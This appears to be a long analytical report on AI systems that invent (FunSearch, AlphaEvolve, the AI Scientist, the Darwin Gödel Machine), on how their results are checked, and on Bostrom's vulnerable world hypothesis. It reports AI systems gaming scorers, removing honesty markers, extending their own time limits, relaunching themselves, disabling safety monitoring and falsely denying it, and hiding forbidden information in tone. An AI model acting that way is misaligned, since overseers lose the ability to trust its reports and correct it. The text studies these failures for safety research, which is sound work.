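Open criticism is closest to Deutsch's theory of how knowledge grows, and mathematicians are already practising it on AI's results. Aaronson notes that OpenAI released its October collection on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. When he wrote a day later, people had understood almost none of the proofs but had begun racing to understand them. According to McBurnett, Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, checking and improving proofs. Mathematicians can use open criticism because a wrong proof does little damage while they look for the mistake.

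Hughes and colleagues favour changing the rules after the fact, but David Collingridge described a difficulty with this approach in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, they may depend on it too much to change it. Correction after the fact did work for CFCs. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

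## Does the ability to invent bring goals of its own?

Bengio's Scientist AI design and Benson-Tilsen's demand for a theory of minds depend on opposite answers to whether a system that gets better at inventing also acquires aims nobody gave it. Benson-Tilsen suspects it does, because a mind has to explore independently to find new things. If he is right, Scientist AI will either invent little or turn into an agent. Bengio traces goals to training that imitates people or rewards a system for the effects of its answers. If so, developers can get inventions without unwanted aims by changing the training, and there is much less reason to demand a theory of minds.

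If Benson-Tilsen is right, unwanted aims should become more common as tasks require more original answers, even in a system that can only submit its work to a checker. If Bengio is right, unwanted aims should depend on how developers train and reward the system, and requiring more originality should not by itself make a difference.

### Inventing inside a fixed loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that invents by pairing a language model with an automatic scorer. A person writes the scorer and the outline of a program, with one function left to improve. The language model receives two earlier versions of that function, in order of score, and writes a new one. The scorer runs the resulting program, discards it if it is invalid or too slow, and otherwise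 stores it with its score. The next prompt uses versions from this store, favouring those with high scores. The cycle repeats about a million times, and the language model doesn't change during the process.

To keep some variety, FunSearch runs several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it empties the half of the populations whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving population.

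FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets, which can be pictured with the card game Set. Each card has four features, and each feature takes one of three values, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three, and a cap set is a collection of cards containing no such three. The largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512, larger than any that mathematicians knew, though only 4 of its 140 runs found it.

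Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets can grow. If the largest one with n features has c(n) cards, they look for the highest value that c(n)^(1/n) can approach. The 512 cards give 512^(1/8), or about 2.18. With a related construction, FunSearch raised the proven lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The proven upper bound is still 2.756. People contributed to this result by noticing a symmetry in one of the programs and telling FunSearch to search only for symmetric solutions.

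AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49.

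Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A fixed loop can therefore help improve itself, but engineers set it this task. AlphaEvolve's users supply its goals, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state.

The developers of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve describe only one kind of misbehaviour, in which programs scored well without solving the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprises from AI research, includes examples from Alex Novikov, who worked on both systems. Some FunSearch programs returned malformed answers that the scorer mishandled, and FunSearch also found a way to tamper with the correct answer the scorer used for comparison. *Mathematical exploration and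 discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited similar flaws on some of the 67 problems in the study. For example, if a function must never be negative but the scorer tests it at only 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass.

None of this requires an intention to cheat. If one program in 100,000 happens to exploit a flaw, a run of a million programs will produce about ten that do, and the scorer will keep them because they score well.

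An even simpler program has produced a new scientific idea. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote software that assembled virtual optics experiments at random and saved useful arrangements as parts for later ones. He wanted to create complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. The program found a way to entangle particles in ten dimensions, when he had thought his equipment allowed at most nine. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know and nobody had applied to this kind of problem. Physicists have since built on the idea. This is good evidence that some invention needs nothing like a goal beyond the search rule, though it doesn't show that all invention works this way.

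### Systems with more freedom

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators, tries to do a whole research project in machine learning. It proposes ideas within a field the user chooses, drops those too close to published work, codes and runs the experiments, and writes a paper, which a separate program then reviews.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three AI-generated papers to a conference workshop with the organizers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also selected the most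 promising work at each stage. Common faults included naive ideas, faulty experiments and invented citations.

The system sometimes changed the conditions of its own experiments. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours. When one ran over, the system edited its code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The original paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), describes another run in which the system's code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In a third run, the system saved its progress so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte.

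The developers told Dharna and colleagues that the system was looking for ways to run longer and improve its chance of success, and that such attempts were easy to spot and patch. That explanation fits the longer time limit, but it fits the relaunching less well because it crashed the run. The terabyte of files looks like ordinary bad programming. The original paper says the system had minimal sandboxing, or isolation from the rest of the computer, although the developers call the sandbox "controlled" in their 2026 account.

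A different design would have made the request for more time unremarkable. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a research system that sets its own time limits up to a fixed maximum. Such a system can give itself four hours if the maximum allows it, and editing its own code won't raise the maximum if that is enforced elsewhere.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around its own language model. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The program starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and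 writes it into its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same.

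In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues aimed to stop the agent from claiming that it had used a tool when it hadn't. They had the software leave a marker whenever a tool ran, and used the markers to calculate a score from 0 to 2. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 through honest improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after two changes by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The agent still made false claims, but the check could no longer detect them.

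Zhang and colleagues explain this as optimizing the measure instead of solving the problem. They report that the agents did this more often when they could read the scoring code, but give no figures. The task was the same whether or not the agents could see the code, so the difference came from what they knew about the score, not from how inventive they had to be. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, which ran in a sandbox with strict time limits.

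A change that games the evaluation can also last without any person or agent wanting it to. Offspring in this system inherit their parent's code, so the descendants of an agent that removed the markers would start without them.

### Incidents with agents in use

The OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails after losing the instruction to ask first was not inventing anything. The agent that added instructions to its own configuration file comes closer to choosing its own direction. But Sheth and colleagues note that users can now install "Self-Evolve" add-ons, which let agents change their instructions and memory without asking. People have therefore allowed some of this drift.

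The two incidents don't show open-ended systems developing drives of their own, which Sheth and colleagues think may happen. Nobody has reported that the email agent went on to delete things in other tasks, as it might have if it had developed a drive to delete.

OpenAI's cases are more troubling. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

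Persistence could explain why an agent removes an obstacle, but it less easily explains why the agent later falsely denies doing so. The agent may have been protecting an aim, or its training may have rewarded answers people like to hear. A list of published cases can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

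### Gaming a score and having a goal

A system that games a score may have no aim that outlasts the task. A system with a lasting goal would pursue the same outcome after its task had changed, accept a lower score to get it, or resist attempts to remove the goal. Gaming usually stops when someone repairs the score. For example, Dharna and colleagues describe a language model that wrote programming puzzles while a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the puzzle didn't need, and the second model included those skills in its labels. The developers solved the problem by hiding the comments.

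A system can game its objective without having a mind. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver, which scored almost perfectly by picking up signals from nearby computers. The design was ingenious but didn't solve the intended problem, and few people would say that the algorithm wanted to receive radio signals.

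The collection's closest case to a lasting drive comes from artificial life. In 2001, researchers tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each new program and removing the fast ones. Programs evolved that stopped copying during the test and resumed afterwards, so the tendency to copy survived the attempt to limit it. But this drive came from competition rather than from the ability to invent, since programs that copied faster left more descendants. Evolution only invented a new way to serve it.

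Inventiveness can still make reward gaming worse. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They improved the agent's exploration by adding a language model's ratings of what counts as progress. The agent then earned the reward 40% of the time without leaving the first level, by eating a mould that causes hallucinations and waiting until a monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that this one did because it explored better. A badly specified aim may therefore be more dangerous in an inventive system, even if inventing gives the system no new aims.

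This also matters for designs without goals. Scientist AI would use a neutral predictor to judge ideas from a separate generator. Even if the predictor is perfectly honest, developers who repeatedly select the ideas it rates highest may end up with ideas that exploit its mistakes, as FunSearch's programs exploited the scorer.

### Invention or autonomy

The freer systems misbehaved in more ways than the fixed loops, but this doesn't show that invention was the cause, because the freer systems also had more autonomy, longer tasks and more tools. The table compares the systems by what they invented and what they controlled.

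| System | What it invented | What it controlled | Reported misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Record cap sets | One function in a program | Gamed the scorer |
| AlphaEvolve | New constructions and algorithms | Marked parts of a program | Gamed the scorer |
| AI Scientist | One paper of workshop quality | Its topics and experiment code | Extended a time limit, relaunched itself |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Better tools for a coding agent | Its own code | Gamed a measure |
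| OpenClaw agents | Nothing notable in these incidents | A real inbox, its own instructions | Deleted emails, changed its instructions |

The table suggests that autonomy, rather than inventive ability, was the main reason systems behaved badly. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made the strongest discoveries but could do little except submit programs to a scorer. The OpenClaw agents invented nothing notable, yet did the most damage to a user. This evidence is weak because there are only five systems, they ran on different language models, and developers watching an experiment notice different things from a user who discovers that emails are missing.

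Task length could produce much of the difference even if the system's goals stayed the same. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unwanted at each step, the chance of at least one such action is about 2% over 20 steps and about 86% over 2,000. An agent on a long research project would therefore look far worse than one on a short task, even if both were equally likely to misbehave at each step.

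Autonomy and invention may also be hard to separate in practice. A developer who wants more original research has reasons to give the system more time, more tools and more choice of topic. Benson-Tilsen could argue that this supports him, because people will have to grant agency to get the inventions they want. But developers would be choosing to build systems this way, and they could choose differently. The comparison can't test his stronger claim that a mind would develop agency through discovery itself.

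### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could separate the two causes by varying how new an answer must be while keeping everything else the same. Each agent would use the same language model and get the same number of steps. Half would get problems that a known method solves, and half would get problems that need a new idea. Within each half, some agents could only submit answers to a checker, while others could edit their own code, choose which subproblems to work on and use a simulated network.

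The problems that need new ideas could come from results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. The researchers would then know the answers, which could not have been in the model's training data. They would also have to match these problems in difficulty with ones that known methods can solve, since an agent that is stuck has more reason to cheat. A long calculation can be as hard to finish as a short proof that needs a new idea.

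The table gives invented rates of misbehaviour to show what each explanation predicts.

| Type of run | If autonomy is the cause | If invention is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Known method, checker only | 2% | 2% |
| New idea, checker only | 2% | 8% |
| Known method, wide powers | 8% | 2% |
| New idea, wide powers | 8% | 8% |

If only the runs with both a new idea and wide powers went badly, the combination would be the problem. Developers could still let AI invent within a fixed loop, or let it use wide powers on well-understood tasks. About 200 runs of each type would usually be enough to distinguish a 2% rate of bad runs from an 8% rate, but distinguishing 2% from 4% would take more than 1,100 of each.

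The researchers would have to measure gaming and lasting goals separately. To measure gaming, they could leave harmless flaws in the checker and record how often agents exploited them. To look for lasting goals, they could then give each agent an unrelated task and more computing power than the task needed. An agent that used the extra power to return to the old problem, and did worse on the new task as a result, would show something closer to a goal.

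Zhang and colleagues came fairly close to testing this when they compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with a variant that had no archive and could only modify its latest working version. The system with the archive explored more widely and improved more on both coding tests, but the comparison didn't measure misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues said they would release full logs of their runs, so other researchers could count how often each system gamed its tests. That would show whether wider exploration brings more gaming, although exploring widely isn't the same as having to find a new answer.

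In Liu's simulation, the group with an agent for unusual ideas proposed many more unsafe actions than the debating agents did. More adventurous agents seem to propose more dangerous actions, but entering a danger zone on the way to an assigned target is a sign of risky exploration, not of a new goal.

Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of novelty in the experiment. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, and thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Benson-Tilsen worries about minds that go much further. Newer designs also keep less of the system fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment as systems became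 more original and gained control over more of their own design.

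## Can people check ideas they could not have had?

Checking an idea is often far easier than having it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take many tries, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. If all scientific ideas were this easy to check, people would have little need for a theory of minds before accepting an AI's ideas.

The gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it varies widely from field to field. An answer can also pass a check that tests something slightly different from what people wanted. Some scientists think even a correct answer to the right question is worth little if nobody learns from it.

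### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal. Once someone has written a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the author and the length of the proof doesn't matter. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. The kernel itself could have a bug, so it helps if checkers written by different programmers also accept the proof.

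A reader can rely on the theorem without reading its proof. She has to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, which Lean can print. If an author can't yet prove a step and writes "sorry" in its place, Lean lists the gap as an extra axiom.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalized it and left out "greater than 2", an AI could disprove the statement by pointing out that 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Lean's conventions can cause similar errors. In its standard library, any number divided by zero is zero, so a statement that doesn't exclude zero may mean something its author didn't intend.

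There is little risk that a famous problem will be formalized incorrectly without anyone noticing. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, has for years contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis only a few lines long, which a number theorist can compare with the textbook version. The risk grows when an AI invents its own concepts, because people have to understand those concepts before they can tell what a theorem about them means. A flawed definition could leave an impressive-looking theorem with no real content. Lean's guarantee that a proof is correct is therefore more useful for questions people posed than for questions an AI chose itself.

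Lean can also accept a proof that nobody understands. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) writes that AI often produces cryptic solutions full of needless complications. They may be correct and contain important new ideas, but he says going through them can be "exceptionally unpleasant".

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Physicists usually check a calculation by repeating it or testing its result, and seldom write their arguments in Lean. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts and gave them to AI agents to solve alone. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers turned the answers into hard-to-guess numbers so that they could grade them automatically. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search, at an average cost of $2.33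 per problem, and 46 without it. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, so another run could give slightly different scores.

Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two weaker models used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, an error that an expert would notice quickly.

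Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right. This is good evidence that people can check work they would have got wrong themselves, at least when a disagreement shows them where to look.

But the check depended on a disagreement. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. Shared mistakes are plausible because models learn from papers that experts wrote. This answer key was also not the only faulty one in the field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes how experts regraded leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations.

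Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number doesn't prove the reasoning behind it is sound. Two errors can cancel, or a formula can be right for the case tested and wrong for others.

Physicists working on a new problem have no known answer to compare theirs with, but they can test whether a result makes sense in cases they already understand. For example, Einstein's formula for the energy of a moving object has to agree with Newton's at low speeds. Such tests catch many errors, but they can't establish that a formula is right, since Newton's formula also passes this one and is badly wrong near the speed of light.

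A correct calculation also doesn't show that the theory describes nature or that the question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a calculation with a definite answer only late in a project, after choosing a theory and finding a good question to ask about it. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. They have also found agents poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. The researchers admit that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

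### Experiments in biology

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and program search. In mathematics and program search, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no time or money. In biology, ideas have to be tested by experiment, and each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If each of FunSearch's million or so attempts had been a three-month experiment, and a laboratory could run 1,000 at once, the search would have taken 250 years.

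When a test is imperfect, its positive results become less reliable as the share of wrong ideas grows. Suppose an AI proposes 100 ideas about a disease, of which 10 are right, and an experiment confirms 80% of the right ideas and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, it will confirm 8 right ideas and 4.5 wrong ones, so about 64% of the confirmed ideas will be right. If the AI instead proposes 1,000 ideas and still only 10 are right, the experiment will confirm about 8 right ideas and 50 wrong ones, so only about 14% of the confirmed ideas will be right.

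In mathematics, a proof checker rejects every false proof, so extra candidates only take more computing time. In biology, a more prolific inventor can make each positive result less trustworthy. Biologists can repeat the experiment on the ideas that passed. If the two rounds' errors are independent, the second round raises the share of passing ideas that are right from 14% to about 72%, but it takes another three months and wrongly rejects some of the right ideas.

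Fang and colleagues report that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed. They propose that AI keep reviewing hypotheses as results come in and record which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose the experiments. This record would help with the false positives above, since a biologist could see how many ideas had failed before one succeeded. Experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow.

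### What a score can verify

Many fields have neither a proof checker nor a long tradition of experiments, and researchers in them often rely on a score. A study that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how productive this can be and where it fails. In the study, a team of agents based on Anthropic's model Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

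The score measures how much of a performance gap a training method closes. The bottom of the gap is how well the weak model does by itself, and the top is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers:

performance gap recovered = (result − bottom) / (top − bottom).

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 90%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers half the gap.

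Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. According to Anthropic's announcement, they reached 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined research, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison was unequal, because two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result still shows that agents can do this kind of research cheaply and well.

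Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The strong model in the experiment had only about 4 billion parameters, so the 97% score was real evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about the large models that companies sell. The agents had found a method that scored well, while the researchers wanted one that worked in general.

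A score can be misleading even when agents don't game it. If agents try 1,000 useless methods and random variation shifts each score by about 2 points, the best method will appear to gain more than 6 points. Researchers can guard against this by testing that method on data not used in the search. Anthropic's researchers also found that their agents gamed the score in ways nobody had anticipated. They concluded that designing good evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in this kind of safety research.

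A more basic problem than the size of the models is that the researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers. In the situation the experiment imitates, AI would be more capable than its supervisors, and nobody would have the correct answers to many questions. In its report on a later experiment, Anthropic accepts that measuring success in alignment research is enormously challenging. In that experiment, Claude trained models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception and flattery. These tests give people more ways to catch a failure, but people still have to rely on the tests.

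### Rewarding only steps that people can judge

Another approach is to stop training AI to find strategies that people can't assess. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose doing this through "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for results, including results many steps later, so it can teach the agent a long plan that gets high scores for reasons nobody understands. With this method, an overseer estimates how useful each step will be, and the agent's training ignores what happens afterwards.

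In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes the sum of its present and future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ for the next, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. MONA replaces this sum with

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

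The simplest of the three experiments took place on a small grid. An agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera was meant to end the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera with a second box and then score twice. An honest solution of 5 steps would earn 0.95 points and a 15-step trick would earn 1.85, so ordinary training rewards the trick more. With MONA, the agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. The researchers calculated its approval from the behaviour they wanted.

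In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA had a lower score but wrote better programs.

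In the remaining experiment, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hid nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA did not learn this code, and it performed about as well as it could without using nationality.

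In MONA, the overseer has to judge a step before seeing its result. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers instead based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with each rewritten application, and the hidden code returned. MONA is therefore quite different from most checks in science, which depend on seeing what happens.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For example, the programming model could write a program that contains the expected answer to each test. An agent could also learn to make bad steps look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest combining MONA with other safeguards and keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

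MONA's larger drawback is that it limits invention. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They developed the method for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for present ones, whose mistakes they consider detectable and limited in harm.

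MONA still allows ideas people could not have had. Recognizing a good plan is usually easier than thinking of it, and an overseer could get help from a research team or a prediction market. But MONA excludes ideas whose value becomes clear only once someone has tried them. In Go and formal mathematics, developers have little reason to exclude such ideas, since they can check the outcome using the rules of the game or a proof checker. MONA is more attractive in fields where the outcome is hard to measure and a mistake could do serious harm.

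### Understanding as a condition in its own right

Many scientists would object to relying on even a perfect verifier, because they want to understand the answers. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems. In their view, a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. They consider solving problems only a proxy for that understanding, which rushing out answers may damage. They also object that hurried announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

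Mathematicians disagree about this. Timothy Gowers, in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians wrote that proof in pieces, and each author could explain their own piece.

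Cohn argues that understanding matters for practical reasons too, because people who lack it often ask the wrong question, and a correct answer may not be what they need. He therefore doubts that anyone can separate the usefulness of mathematics from understanding it. This is a serious objection to treating AI as a machine that answers questions, but it applies more in some cases than in others. An engineer who needs to know whether a particular program can crash gains a lot from a verified answer, even if nobody enjoys reading the proof.

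Understanding also affects whether people will be able to check AI in the future. Someone has to notice that a formal statement is missing a condition, or find the error when two calculations disagree. People acquire that skill largely by solving problems themselves. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, and that supervisors can no longer assign them to get an original result. If students stop doing such work and nothing replaces it, fewer people will be able to judge the next generation of AI results.

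STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to send a video explaining each paper they submit for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human and take responsibility for the work. Although no author may submit more than five papers, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

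The video must last about 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author presenting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A correct and important proof could therefore be rejected because nobody can explain it. This is a reasonable way to choose conference speakers, but not to decide whether a theorem is true. Authors can also partly evade the rule by rehearsing an explanation that AI wrote, and reviewers don't have to watch the video. STOC describes its new policies as experiments.

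Mohammad Hosseini goes further in *Does science need autonomous AI?* (2026) and would keep autonomous AI out of science. He considers science a human activity and thinks people become an add-on when their role is to verify what machines produce. He would have people do the science and AI check it. He also worries that scientists who can't see how a result arose will report it without its uncertainties, and that the public will trust them less.

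The physics test supports half of his proposal, because Astra's answers helped experts find errors in their own work. But a science that used AI only in this way would give up most of the ideas people could not have had. Hosseini doubts that the claimed gains in speed and cost are real, and notes that people must still sort through a lot of poor output. His doubts may be justified in many fields, but they are hard to maintain about mathematics after the proofs of 2026.

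Ai2, a research institute that builds open AI models, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Many welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork. They wanted to verify the method as well as the answer, including which studies an agent had left out and which files it had opened. By that standard, an agent that reached the right result by reading confidential patient records would fail. The interviewees were divided between excitement about faster progress and deep concern about their own role. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach, and another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if they had learned nothing. Seventeen people from an existing network can't represent all scientists, but their answers show why accuracy alone isn't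 enough to decide what to delegate.

### How the checks compare

The table gives rough costs and times for checking one result. A person can also combine checks, as when a chemist runs a simulation before an experiment.

| Field | Usual check | Cost | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Computing time | Minutes to days | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
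| Other mathematics | Specialists read the proof | Expert labour | Weeks to years | Subtle errors in long arguments |
| Theoretical physics | Independent calculation | Expert labour, or a few dollars for AI | Hours to days | Shared mistakes, or a theory that doesn't fit nature |
| AI research | Score on a benchmark | Low for small models, high for large ones | Hours to weeks | Gaming, or failure on other models |
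| Laboratory biology | Experiment | Materials, equipment and labour | Days to months | Effects the experiment doesn't measure |
| Medicine | Clinical trial | Often tens of millions of dollars | Years | Rare or late side effects |

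## Are some inventions dangerous whoever makes them?

An invention can pass every check, come from an AI that does what its users want, and still leave people much less safe. In Wentworth's example, a garage fusion generator works as promised but is easy to turn into a bomb. If AI is likely to invent things like this, better verifiers and alignment won't be enough, and some conditions will have to apply to the knowledge itself.

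### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks luck, rather than careful policy, explains why nobody has drawn a black one.

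Nuclear weapons are his main example of luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have such weapons. But when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would require materials so hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, many people could have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed the materials or kept the secret for long.

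Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting mass destruction. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over ten years.

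Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, and it has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain both the means and an incentive to destroy | Nuclear arsenals that favour whoever strikes first |
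| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the total is devastating | Global warming several times worse than the real one |

An aligned AI would help with some of these cases more than others. It would warn people of a hidden risk if it noticed one, but it could miss the risk, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb did in 1954. They assumed that only one of two kinds of lithium would contribute to the explosion, so they expected 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). In the two cases driven by incentives, an AI that loyally served one government or customer could make the problem worse, since each of them has a reason to go ahead.

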